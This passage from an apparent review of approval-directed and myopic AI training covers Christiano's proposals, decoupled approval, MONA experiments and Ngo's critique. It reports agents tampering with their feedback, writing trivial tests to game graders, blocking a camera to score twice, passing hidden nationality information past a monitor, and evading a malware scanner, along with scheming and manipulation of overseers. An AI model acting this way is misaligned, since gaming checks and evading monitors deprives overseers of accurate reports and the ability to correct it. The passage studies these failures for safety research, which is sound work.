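Christiano distinguishes attacks the operator can recover from and those they can't. If A describes throwing away a lost memory stick as "removing debris", B can point out that the description is misleading. But if A's proposal contains a threat, or code that takes over the operator's computer, the operator may approve it before B can object. The main defence is that operators would already have seen the tricks of slightly weaker systems. Christiano had also suggested passing each output through a less intelligent filter first, but he dropped this because A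 and B might learn to communicate with the filter.

An agent that cares only about its next rating can still gain by being persuasive. The discussion around *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, a July 2026 post by the safety researcher Steven Byrnes, includes the example of an AI that wants people to be pleased with its plan for making future AI safe. The AI would try to convince them, and people do accept wrong plans, as the continuing disagreement among experts suggests. An AI that wanted people to be pleased in the long run would be worse, because it could gain by taking control of them. Caring only about the next rating removes that incentive.

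### Predicting Hugh in unfamiliar cases

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, objected to the crater argument. According to Christiano's account of the objection, a system that learns to predict people might predict that they approve of whatever maximises expected utility, but use a slightly different notion of utility from theirs. It might then predict that its users would approve of a plan that kills them, because that plan has the highest expected utility by its own calculation.

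Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction. Even a crude model of people should include the fact that they don't endorse plans that leave them dead, and a reasonable predictor should at least be uncertain. He left open how far this seems obvious only because we are humans predicting humans.

Ryan Carey, commenting on the same essay, pointed out that the answer depends on how the agent uses the predictions. Suppose one action in a million is harmful but the predictor rates it higher than any good action. An agent that samples ordinary human actions will almost never take such an action. An agent that compares a million actions and takes the top-rated one has about a 63% chance of taking a harmful one.

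The experiments with step graders support Carey, since models learned in training to produce empty phrases that got full marks. Nobody corrected those graders during training, whereas Hugh can keep adding real ratings. But he can correct a mistake only after someone has noticed it, so Christiano's reply is convincing for familiar dangers but much less so for unfamiliar ones.

The two sides also disagree about how easily an AI can learn to avoid side effects. Defending the approach in a comment on Arbital, one person imagines a user who asks an AI to paint all the cars pink. The AI treats the request as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of, and pinkness is only one consideration. The user would also reject a plan with huge side effects, so the AI should learn to avoid them. The critics doubt that this will be easy to learn and want a solution that doesn't depend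 on it.

### Goals on the inside

Arthur has to work out what Hugh would say, and it might pursue a goal to do so. For example, it might run a calculation because it expects the result to improve its predictions. An agent that looks approval-directed from the outside could therefore have internal goals. Christiano called this probably the most important question to follow up.

Christiano suggested making the internal decisions approval-directed too, so that Arthur runs a calculation because Hugh would approve of running it. This would also help against persuasion, because Hugh wouldn't approve of a search for ways to fool him, even if he would have fallen for the result. In an example from Christiano's own programming, he needed a function to choose between two methods at each step of a calculation. He could have labelled some cases "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to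 predict his choice.

The idea can't extend to every operation, because predicting Hugh's approval already requires a computer to move data around. The lowest-level operations follow instructions that somebody wrote or that training produced. For current systems, the difficulty is in training. In 2014 Christiano thought a search that judged agents only by their behaviour probably couldn't produce an approval-directed one. His 2016 protocol relies on reinforcement learning, which is a search of that kind, and he noted that such methods adjust everything inside the system to improve its outputs. He asked whether overseers could train the internal steps directly, but had no theory of how approved parts would combine into an approved whole.

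### Pride as a working example

Byrnes doubts that Christiano's methods for building such agents would work, but wants to keep the idea. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), he builds on a comparison that Abram Demski made in 2018. An agent that tries to get a high output from its utility function may rewrite the function, but one that evaluates its plans with the current function won't, because rewriting it would score low. Similarly, an agent that tries to get a high rating from its overseer may brainwash them, but brainwashing gets a low score if the agent evaluates its plans by what the overseer would think of them now.

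Byrnes thinks people already work a bit like this. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, and Hugh values honesty. Alex could win Hugh's praise later by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest. But as soon as Alex thinks of this plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it, which makes him less likely to go through with it. Byrnes attributes this to what he calls Approval Reward, a hypothetical part of the brain's built-in reward system that makes it pleasant to act as an admired person would want. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he also uses it to explain why people don't always pursue power ruthlessly, which he expects future AIs to do.

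The comparison helps answer the objection that approval direction makes no sense in a capable mind, but it doesn't show how to build an approval-directed agent. Byrnes lists two difficulties. First, no person could rate the billions or trillions of plans that an AI would consider, so the agent needs a learned substitute for Hugh, which may approve of different things than he would. Second, if the agent is inventing new technology, neither Hugh nor an imitation of him will understand many of its ideas well enough to judge them.

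One commenter adds that no feedback corrects imagined approval if it drifts from what is actually good. Byrnes says he doesn't know whether the human example leads to a solution. In a reply below the 2025 post, he says he has strong concerns that Approval Reward won't work in a very capable AI, but no proof that it can't.

### Rating one action and taking another

Researchers have made more progress on a narrower problem, which is an agent that interferes with its ratings after the overseer has given them. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, proposed a remedy two years before Uesato's study of school word problems. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one of them, $a$, and asks the overseer to rate the other, $k$. Training then uses the rating to adjust the probability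 of $k$:

$$\tilde d = \delta(s,k) + c_{s'}, \qquad \Delta\theta = \alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ is the parameters of the policy $\pi_\theta$, $\Delta\theta$ is the change to them, and $\alpha$ sets the size of that change. The overseer's true approval of $k$ in state $s$ is $\delta(s,k)$. The agent receives $\tilde d$, which also includes any corruption $c_{s'}$ in the state $s'$ that action $a$ led to. A higher rating makes $k$ more likely relative to the alternatives.

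Suppose a robot can either clean, which deserves a rating of 1, or knock the dial that records its ratings. Knocking the dial deserves 0 but adds 5 points to the next rating. The robot currently chooses each action half the time.

| Action under review | True approval | Average recorded rating if the robot takes the action it asks about | Average recorded rating with separate draws |
|---|---|---|---|
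| Clean | 1 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Knock the dial | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

With separate draws, the robot still knocks the dial half the time, which adds 2.5 points on average to both ratings. Cleaning stays 1 point ahead, as it should. In general, the corruption's contribution to the expected adjustment is the average of $c_{s'}$ times the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$. The second average is zero because the action probabilities always add up to 1, so the expected adjustment is the same as with uncorrupted ratings.

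The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every action. Uesato and colleagues say this assumption is too strong for many real settings, because some actions might raise only their own ratings. If knocking the dial added 5 points only when the overseer was rating dial-knocking, its average rating would be 5 times the probability that the robot knocks the dial. Cleaning would have the higher average rating only while that probability was below 20%. So the method might still work for an agent that rarely tampers to begin with. Uesato and colleagues suspect something similar but haven't proved it.

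They also assume that the overseer judges accurately and accounts for an action's later effects. The agent can then ignore future ratings, which amounts to setting $\gamma$ to 0. Rating an action that the agent didn't take is harder than rating one it did, because the overseer has to imagine what would have followed.

### Apples, blocks and a locked door

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world. An agent collected small apples worth 1 point each and could unlock a door to reach a large apple worth 10. The distance between two blocks recorded the agent's feedback, so the agent could change the recorded number by pushing a block. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback was ever off by more than 10.

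They compared an ordinary agent that counted future rewards with agents that considered only the next approval rating. They used two kinds of learning algorithm for approval: policy gradients, which adjust action probabilities directly as in the formula above, and Q-learning, which estimates a score for each action.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards, recorded by the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
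| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, beyond the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% rate is presumably accidental. The rate for decoupled approval with policy gradients was no higher.

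Most of the improvement came from approval itself. The agents with ordinary approval ratings threw a block if they came across one on the way to an apple, but didn't go looking for blocks. Ignoring later ratings might therefore be enough if chances to tamper are far from the route the task requires. Uesato and colleagues think decoupling matters more when a single action is a broad instruction, since carrying it out could include tampering.

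The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. But the agent that did train against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

These results address one of the hardest parts of the problem, but in a setting where the rest is easy. A network trained on the true rewards supplied the approval, so the overseer was never fooled about which action was best. The agents also needed around 100 million steps, far more than people could rate, and each figure averages only two or three training runs. Decoupling keeps an agent from benefiting when it corrupts a good judgement, but it can't help if the overseer's judgement is already bad, or if an action persuades the overseer to rate that same action highly.

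### Ratings before and after a purchase

A chatbot that misleads a customer raises the customer's rating of its own answer. Seeing the result first would help the customer rate the answer. In the shopping experiment, in which language models played the customers, Liang and colleagues compared ratings given before and after a simulated result. For the ratings given after, the simulated customer made a choice, another call to a language model reported how the purchase had turned out, and the customer then said which of two conversations was better. The researchers collected 11,000 such comparisons for each kind of advice, and also tested restaurant recommendations and course advising.

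They then tried the shopping chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Each person received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask a chatbot about that feature or the price before deciding whether to buy. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 straight away. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Buyers could return the product, and a return counted as regret.

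| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally at first, although one of them left its users worse off than if they had bought nothing. Immediate ratings of that chatbot did not correlate significantly with true utility. An overseer in the users' position couldn't have told which chatbot to approve of, and more ratings of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

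The improvement also carried over to tasks outside shopping. On a set of tests for made-up information, the chatbot trained with simulated results averaged 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the one trained on immediate ratings. But the human study was fairly small, with 10 shopping scenarios, and it used replies the researchers had generated in advance. Participants were also given a requirement to meet, which is simpler than deciding for themselves what they wanted.

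The chatbot can't influence a simulator that has no access to the conversation, but it can still exploit the simulator's errors. Suppose the simulator reports a television's resolution but not how long the set will last. Training will then favour recommending sets that have the right resolution but break after a year, if they also please customers in other ways. Farquhar and colleagues advise against simulated hindsight for very capable systems because of this kind of gaming.

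Christiano's proposal doesn't fully avoid this. He lists hindsight among the resources the imagined Hugh could use, although the bridge example shows why Hugh should rate the decision by what Arthur knew at the time. Even an overseer who never waits for the result has to learn from past results which actions tend to work. If Hugh approves of a cleaning method because offices cleaned that way have always looked clean, he may be approving of a robot that sweeps the dirt under the cupboards.

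## Training each step only on its own approval

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA, short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval", a method for training an agent on ratings that an overseer gives before seeing the results of the agent's actions. The agent learns from one step at a time, and the overseer thinks further ahead when rating each step. Farquhar and colleagues say Christiano's approval-directed agents have a similar aim, and that they wanted to define this aim precisely and test it.

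### Two training objectives

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the action at step $t$ to increase the whole return from that step onwards:

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

MONA adjusts the same action to increase only

$$r^I_t + r^A_t.$$

The immediate reward, $r^I_t$, is what the environment gives the agent right after the action. The approval, $r^A_t$, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's later prospects. In practice, developers run the agent for an episode, split the record into one-step episodes, add each step's approval to its immediate reward, and run a standard training algorithm on the result.

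A MONA agent can still carry out long plans. If the overseer understands why a cleaning robot will need a full bucket, filling the bucket earns approval at once, even though the floor gets clean much later. The foresight comes from the overseer, so the robot learns only plans whose steps look useful to the overseer. (With perfect approval, it would also learn the best possible policy.)

The overseer can base its approval of an action on any amount of thought about what the action will lead to, but not on what actually happened after the agent took it.

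### Why scoring the steps isn't enough

Process supervision also scores each step, but developers often train a step on the scores of later steps too. An agent can then be rewarded for a step that the overseer dislikes if it leads to higher scores later.

The small world with the boxes and the camera shows how. The agent should push one box into the hole, but it can block the camera with a box and then score twice. Suppose an overseer gives 0.3 points for a first push towards the hole and takes away 0.3 for a first push in front of the camera, which looks pointless. Ignoring the small cost of each step and any later approval, the two plans earn:

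| First push | Approval for it | Points from boxes later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the hole | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| In front of the camera | −0.3 | 2 | 1.7 |

Ordinary training compares the totals and teaches the agent to block the camera. To prevent that, the overseer would have to set the two ratings more than 1 point apart, which requires knowing how much the agent would gain by blocking the camera. MONA compares only the approval for the first push, so a mild preference is enough, even if the overseer doesn't know that a hack exists.

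Farquhar and colleagues conclude that combining step scores with ordinary training favours a process that both looks good and earns a high final reward. If the final reward is faulty, the agent still learns to exploit it, and the good-looking steps make the exploitation harder to notice.

### What the agent has a reason to influence

They support this argument with a theorem about causal influence diagrams, which have a node for each action, state and reward, and an arrow wherever one directly affects another. The diagrams also mark the rewards that training tries to increase. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could earn more of the marked rewards by controlling that thing directly. For a single decision, a diagram allows this incentive exactly when arrows lead from the action, through that thing, to a marked reward.

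In ordinary training, every later reward is marked, and a chain leads to each one:

$$a_t \to s_t \to s_{t+1} \to \dots \to s_k \to r_k$$

(Here $s_t$ is the state right after the action.) The agent therefore has a control incentive over every later state and reward. Under MONA, the only marked rewards are $r^I_t$ and $r^A_t$, and the only chains are

$$a_t \to s_t \to r^I_t \qquad\text{and}\qquad a_t \to s_t \to r^A_t.$$

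The agent has a control incentive over its immediate reward, its current approval and the state right after its action. It has none over later states or rewards, because no arrow leads from them to a marked reward.

Suppose an office robot breaks a mug. Under ordinary training, it can gain by hiding the pieces if this improves its marks at tomorrow's inspection. Under MONA, tomorrow's marks don't affect how training adjusts today's action, so hiding the pieces is rewarded only if the overseer approves of it today. But the robot still gains if it can persuade the overseer today that the mug was already broken. The theorem explicitly leaves this incentive in place. A chatbot that flatters its user in a single reply has the same incentive, which MONA doesn't remove either.

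Farquhar and colleagues also imagine an agent that makes money online and discovers that it can send ransomware. A scanner catches the malicious code. If developers use the scanner's alarms as a penalty in ordinary training, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a MONA agent wouldn't learn this, because compressing the code doesn't look any more useful to the overseer. This seems right if the agent compresses the code in one step and sends it in another. If it does both in one step, avoiding the scanner's penalty raises the reward for that step.

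### Writing tests, then code

The first experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on simple Python problems. The model first wrote ten tests, each giving an input and the expected output. Another copy of the model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, but ignored how well they covered the problem. The model then wrote a program, which scored up to 1 point for the share of those tests it passed, minus a penalty for length. The test score counted a tenth as much as the program score.

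The researchers trained on 649 problems, held back 500 for evaluation, and ran each method with ten random seeds. Both methods used the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary training also credited the tests with the reward for the program that followed.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, every test used the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the program returned its input unchanged. Later in training, the programs returned a fixed value. This earned a high measured reward, but the programs did badly on proper tests that the model never saw. The MONA model earned less measured reward but did better on the proper tests. Both models tried the hack during training, so MONA's advantage didn't come from failing to find it.

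Two design choices affect how much this experiment shows. The length penalty was typically between 0.2 and 1 point, which gave the model an unusually strong incentive to write short, useless programs. The researchers also told the model, Gemini, that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution, because it already solved such problems too well for training to improve it. Without this instruction, ordinary training still led to the hack, while MONA avoided the hack but taught the model nothing new.

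MONA didn't reward thorough tests either, since the scorer ignored coverage. It only removed the incentive to make the tests useless, so a model that started out writing poor tests might have kept writing them.

### Deciding on loans without using nationality

In the second experiment, the same language model read an invented loan application and wrote a summary of the relevant facts. It then accepted or rejected the application based only on the summary. A second model monitored the summary and deducted up to 1 point for any direct or indirect reference to the applicant's nationality. The decision earned 1 point if it matched the correct label in the data and lost 1 point otherwise.

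The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted every label, while comparing income with expenses predicted only 70%. A model that ignores nationality can therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per decision. A much higher average suggests that the model is using the forbidden information.

In five runs with each method, ordinary training exceeded this limit and MONA settled near it. The monitor almost never penalized either method, and average penalties were below 0.002 points. Ordinary training had taught the model to pass on the forbidden information without the monitor detecting it.

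To confirm this, Farquhar and colleagues changed the nationality in each application but kept everything else the same, including the label. The ordinarily trained model's reward fell sharply, while the MONA model's barely changed. This is stronger evidence than the scores alone because it shows that nationality caused the ordinarily trained model's decisions.

In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so the model earned points for mentioning nationality. It still used nationality in its decisions without openly mentioning it, so the penalty wasn't what caused the concealment. The researchers suspect that the model already avoided the subject before this training began, and that this made hidden use easier to learn than open use.

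They also checked whether the hack took two coordinated steps. They gave the summaries to a frozen model, which was no longer learning, and compared its decisions with the trained model's. Early in ordinary training, the frozen model could exploit the summaries almost as well, so the trained model hadn't yet needed to learn how to read them. Later, the trained model did much better with its own summaries than the frozen model did, because its writing and reading had adapted to each other.

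### A camera that the agent can block

The third experiment used the box-pushing world, with a four-by-four grid and up to 50 steps per episode. The researchers first worked out the best policy for a correct reward, which is positive for the first box pushed into the hole and negative for any others. They used that policy's value function as the approval. The agent trained with MONA still received the faulty reward, plus this approval.

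They trained small neural networks ten times with each method, using a standard algorithm called PPO. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates from the data they released:

| What the agent did | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked the camera and scored twice | 91.5% | 0% |
| Pushed in one box, as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| Failed the task | 0.7% | 0.1% |

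A method could avoid hacks just by keeping the agent from trying them. To rule this out, Farquhar and colleagues began MONA training with an agent that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the hack and adopted the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch.

This is the cleanest result of the three, but also the easiest case for MONA, because the approval came from someone who already knew the right reward and the best way to earn it. The experiment shows that the agent follows good approval even when a hack would earn more reward later, but not whether people could supply such approval for a hard task.

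A further experiment was inconclusive. Two language-model agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each could expect to value the item more than the other did in half of them. The researchers thought ordinary training would teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents briefly tried several ways of doing this, but always returned to competitive bidding. Since ordinary training didn't produce this hack, the experiment couldn't test whether MONA prevents it.

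There seem to be no later published tests of MONA on language models. Heath used the released data to confirm the contrast in the table, but did not repeat the full training and ran new experiments only in the box-pushing world. The evidence from language models is therefore limited to two tasks, each with two steps and designed to make a hack easy to find.

### When approval comes from playing out the rest

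MONA's rule against using results might seem stricter than necessary, because the overseer could let a frozen model finish the job and rate the agent's action by the result. The agent couldn't then coordinate with its later self, which wouldn't be involved. Decoupled approval similarly separates the action the agent takes from the one under review.

Farquhar and colleagues tried this on the loan task. After the agent wrote a summary, a frozen model made the decision, and the reward for that decision served as the approval for the summary. Although the agent still trained on a single step, it learned to pass on the applicant's nationality, and the frozen model used it without having learned to. When the researchers changed the nationality in the applications, the agent's own loan decisions changed.

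The causal diagram shows why this fails. The summary affects the frozen model's decision, which determines the reward, and that reward is now part of the present approval. This creates a new chain from the action through its consequences to a marked reward. The agent can exploit the frozen model even if that model has no goals and learns nothing.

For the same reason, MONA can't use step labels like Math-Shepherd's, which depend on how often a model reaches the right answer from a given step. Such labels are harmless if the check on answers is reliable, as it usually is in mathematics, but then MONA has less to protect against.

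### Looking a few steps ahead

A designer can choose something between MONA and ordinary training by counting the rewards of the next $M$ steps. In slightly simplified notation, training then increases

$$r^I_t + \gamma r^I_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{M-1} r^I_{t+M-1} + r^A_{t+M-1}.$$

With $M = 1$ this is MONA, and with $M$ as long as the episode it is essentially ordinary training. A low discount factor also makes an agent short-sighted, but it reduces the weight of later rewards gradually. With $M = 5$ and no discounting, the next five rewards count in full and later ones don't count.

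Rewards beyond the cut-off can still influence an action indirectly. With $M = 2$, training adjusts the first action using the rewards from steps 1 and 2, and the second action using those from steps 2 and 3. The reward at step 3 therefore shapes what the agent does at step 2, which affects the step 2 reward used to train the first action. Farquhar and colleagues expect this indirect influence to be less dangerous than ordinary training, but say its effects are hard to predict.

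In the box-pushing world, longer horizons made hacking more common but tended to make the agent better at the task. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably. Even with large errors, the agent still performed well without hacking at some horizons. With no approval at all, the agent also needed a longer horizon to achieve anything, but it hacked less than with very inaccurate approval.

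The longest safe horizon depends on how complicated the hack is. In a version where blocking the camera took up to three boxes, the agent started to hack only at longer horizons. A designer who doesn't know what hacks exist can't calculate the limit and has to guess cautiously.

Nor does looking further ahead always increase the return. In one of the paper's examples, the agent chooses between an upper and a lower path. An agent that counts one step earns 91 points in total, while an agent that counts two earns −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on the upper path and −1, 10 and −100 on the lower path produce these totals:

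| Steps counted | Upper path | Lower path | Path chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | Upper |
| 2 | −9 | 9 | Lower |
| 3 | 91 | −91 | Upper |

The one-step agent is lucky that the path with the better first reward also ends well. If the first move of a long hack happens to look good by itself, a short-sighted agent may make that move and then find the rest of the hack within reach. Farquhar and colleagues therefore can't prove that MONA rules out any particular class of hacks, but they think such accidents are much less likely than hacks found by a search for high long-term reward.

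MONA doesn't prevent hacks that fit inside one step, so the size of a step matters as much as the number of steps. A step could be one click or a whole afternoon's work. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps small enough that the overseer can judge them and that no single step can do unacceptable harm, but nobody knows how small that is for a very capable system.

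### Ngo's case against myopic training

Five years before MONA, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued in *Arguments against myopic training* (2020) that this kind of method has major drawbacks and no clear safety benefit. Rohin Shah, who later became MONA's senior author, wrote several of the replies below the essay.

The drawback of myopic training is that the overseer has to predict an action's results. If an agent sends an email and nobody knows yet whether it was a good idea, the overseer in ordinary training can give it 0 points and reward the agent later, when a helpful answer arrives, but in myopic training the overseer has to judge the email immediately. Ngo thinks AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, would have been delayed by years or decades if training it had required understanding the merits of every move.

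Shah accepted that this is a handicap when people can specify the right reward. But when an action's results take decades to appear, someone has to predict them, and he would rather have the overseer do it than trust the agent to. He also expected overseers to get help from other AI systems, so that together they would know more than the agent. Ngo's objection is therefore strongest for tasks with quick, reliable results, where there is also the least reason to use MONA.

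### Does approval just hide a reward?

Ngo's next argument is mathematical. Take any approval function $M(s,a)$, which gives a rating to every action in every state. There is always a reward for which these ratings are exactly the best achievable returns:

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

The formula takes the value of an action and subtracts the discounted value of the best action in the next state. For the two-room robot with room A clean and room B dirty, a perfect overseer would rate moving to B at 19. The best action in the next state is worth 20, so the formula gives 19 − 0.9 × 20 = 1, which is the original reward for one clean room.

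So an agent trained on these ratings one step at a time should learn the same behaviour as one trained on the original reward. Both benefit from working out that B is dirty and that cleaning it will help later. Ngo concludes that if long-term planning is dangerous, myopic training doesn't remove the danger.

Shah agreed that perfect ratings and perfect rewards are interchangeable, but argued that errors in them have different effects. A small mistake in a reward can make a catastrophic plan score highest, because many goals are easier to achieve with more power or with nobody able to interfere. He thinks a small mistake in approval is unlikely to do this, since the overseer would have to approve of the steps towards catastrophe. Another reply pointed out that the formula also turns random ratings into a reward, yet nobody expects an agent that follows random ratings to seek power. So knowing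 that an equivalent reward exists tells us little about how dangerous the agent is.

The replies seem right about isolated errors. Ordinary training teaches an agent to seek out a state whose reward is too high, even from many steps away, whereas a myopic agent takes an action its overseer overrates only when it is already in a position to do so. Ngo accepts this difference for agents that tamper with their feedback, and the agents with ordinary approval in Uesato and colleagues' apple-collecting world behaved this way.

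Ngo doubts that this matters in practice, because with basic precautions an agent is very unlikely to alter its training code by accident. An agent that does alter it probably already intended to, and the real problem is then that intention, which came from somewhere else. This may be true of training code, but Farquhar and colleagues' agents didn't need to touch any code. They found faults in how the task was evaluated, and ordinary training reinforced exploiting them.

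### Can an overseer look ahead without being manipulated?

Ngo's central argument is about overseers whose errors are linked because they all come from the same prediction. He imagines an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda in favour of AI. To rate the first paragraph, the overseer tries to predict the rest of the book, imagines the propaganda and is influenced by it. The overseer then rates the paragraph higher, which reinforces the agent's plan to manipulate.

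An overseer could avoid this by predicting the book only in outline, but Ngo thinks such an overseer couldn't train a very capable agent. To build a rocket, for example, an agent may have to make particular bolts months before it needs them. An overseer who can't foresee why those bolts matter won't approve of making them. But one who predicts in enough detail to approve of the bolts may also predict the book in enough detail to be persuaded by the propaganda.

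The frozen-model result supports the first half of this argument. When the approval came from playing out the rest of the loan decision, the agent learned to exploit that process. In their main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues used much cruder approval, which checked only whether tests were correct or whether a summary mentioned nationality, and the agents still improved without hacking. However, neither task resembles building a rocket, so the experiments don't show whether an overseer can predict enough to be useful without becoming open to manipulation.

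Shah questioned whether overseers have to judge actions by imagining their consequences. He argued that people mostly act on habits and rules of thumb, and that most don't work out the results before rejecting the idea of killing one person for organs that would save five. An overseer might likewise disapprove of a deceptive step regardless of its consequences. He granted that an overseer training a more intelligent agent would probably have to focus on consequences, but thought the overseer could plausibly be the more intelligent of the two. Ngo agreed that their main disagreement was whether overseers can judge actions by anything other than their consequences. He left the question open, because he thought the answer would depend on what happens in practice when AI systems help the overseer.

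They also discussed letting the overseer watch the whole episode before rating each action, which Ngo calls semi-myopic training. The ratings would be better informed, but the incentive for long manipulative plans would return. If ten actions together convince the overseer that things have gone very well, the overseer will approve of all ten. MONA's rule against using actual results excludes this option.

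### Long-term aims that training didn't reward

Even if MONA removes every reward for long-term scheming, the trained model might still scheme. Ngo distinguishes myopic training, which is about how developers adjust a model, from myopic thinking, which is about how the model makes decisions. Myopic training doesn't guarantee myopic thinking. A model may need to think about the distant future to predict what a far-sighted overseer will approve of, and it could come to care about what happens then.

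Shah agreed, and Farquhar and colleagues accept this as a limit of MONA. They say MONA removes an incentive that reinforcement learning creates, but developers may also have given a model a character by other means, and that character might incline it towards hacks that training never rewarded. Such a model could take an innocent-looking step now that commits it to a plan later.

Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* examines whether AI systems might fake good behaviour in training to gain power. He thinks that training models to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to develop aims that reach beyond the training episode, whether the episodes are long or are short but designed to produce long-term planning. MONA with far-sighted approval could be an example of the short kind.

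A model could learn from its ratings to do what the overseer would approve of, or to pursue the results that the overseer seems to want. Both earn the same approval as long as the overseer judges well, and they lead to different actions only when the overseer would reject an effective plan. During training, MONA's ratings discourage the model from choosing such a plan. Farquhar and colleagues tested their agents on the same kinds of task they had trained on, so the results don't show what a model trained this way would do once the ratings stop.

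## How much ability is given up

A MONA agent learns only plans whose steps its overseer rates highly, so it can miss good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Researchers call the performance lost by using a safety method an alignment tax. Some think the tax from rewarding actions instead of outcomes is small or even negative, while others think it could make a very capable system useless.

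Part of the loss in ability is only apparent, because an agent trained to maximise a measured result will nearly always beat a MONA agent on that measure. In the programming experiment, the model with ordinary training scored higher by writing trivial tests, but the MONA model wrote better programs. A fair comparison needs a more reliable measure that neither agent trained on, which may not be available when results are hard to observe.

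### Work with no results to train on

In Ought's 2022 essay, Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that rewarding steps makes it possible to train agents for some tasks where outcome rewards can't be used. For example, a developer can't wait thirty years to see whether a forecast comes true before training the forecaster. When a task has no usable outcome reward, an agent loses no ability by being rewarded for good steps instead.

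Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. Stuhlmüller and Byun want to make long tasks understandable too, by dividing them into short ones that make sense by themselves. For example, an AI asked whether someone should take iron supplements could clarify the question, search for studies, check each for relevance and bias, discard the weak ones and summarise the rest. A person can demonstrate or rate each step without waiting to see whether the iron helped.

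This works only if the task divides that neatly. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that training a whole system on its results can almost always do better on any one measure. They also note that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way replaced ones with separately designed parts. A commenter on Ought's essay doubted that developers who have a measure of results would resist the pressure to train on it. The commenter was more hopeful about reusable parts, such as a general vision network whose training cost could be spread across many kinds of robot arm.

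OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reports a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method, rewarding each reasoning step, also performed better. It bases this on Lightman and colleagues' comparison of graders trained on steps with graders trained on final answers. OpenAI says it is unknown how broadly the result generalises beyond mathematics.

This caution is justified because the test compared graders choosing among finished solutions, not models trained on the graders' scores. Mathematics also suits step labels unusually well, because a reader can check whether one line follows from the previous lines without knowing where the solution is heading. But the value of an email to a supplier depends on what the project needs and what the reply will make possible. A grader who can't judge that may mark down a useful but unfamiliar action and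 reward a useless one that looks professional. Step labels helped in mathematics by showing where a solution went wrong, but they may point to the wrong place when the grader can't tell.

### An agent that cares only about the next audit

Byrnes made the opposing case in 2023 in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, which discusses a proposal that Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, had explained to him. The AI thinks in isolation, possibly for hours, and then proposes a step in the real world. Overseers audit and score a small fraction of the proposals before anyone carries them out, and training uses each score to adjust only the thinking that led to that proposal. The thinking can be incomprehensible, as long as the proposal looks good.

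Byrnes agrees that this would stop training from gradually reinforcing power-seeking that nobody notices. His main complaint is that the AI might achieve very little.

He compares the AI to someone who believes, before sending each email, that the world is about to end and that the boss will then judge whether sending it would have been a good idea. The AI considers the email's consequences only to the extent that the boss might foresee them. He rejects a comparison with an employee who doesn't care about the company, because such an employee still expects to meet the boss next week and knows that people reply to emails.

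The boss also lacks context. Suppose the AI is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper steel. This may be an excellent question, but the boss would need to know a lot about the design and about metallurgy to see why. Byrnes points out that the boss has to pick out the one proposal that advances the project from perhaps a million that look similarly reasonable, because the AI itself has no interest in advancing it. He thinks this could take nearly as much work as redoing the project up to that point.

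When useful proposals are rare, the auditor must make very few mistakes for the agent to make progress reliably. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is useful, and the auditor gives top marks to every useful proposal and to 1% of the useless ones. About 10 useless proposals then tie with the useful one, so an agent that picks among them at random makes progress about 9% of the time. If only one proposal in a million is useful, about 10,000 useless ones tie with it.

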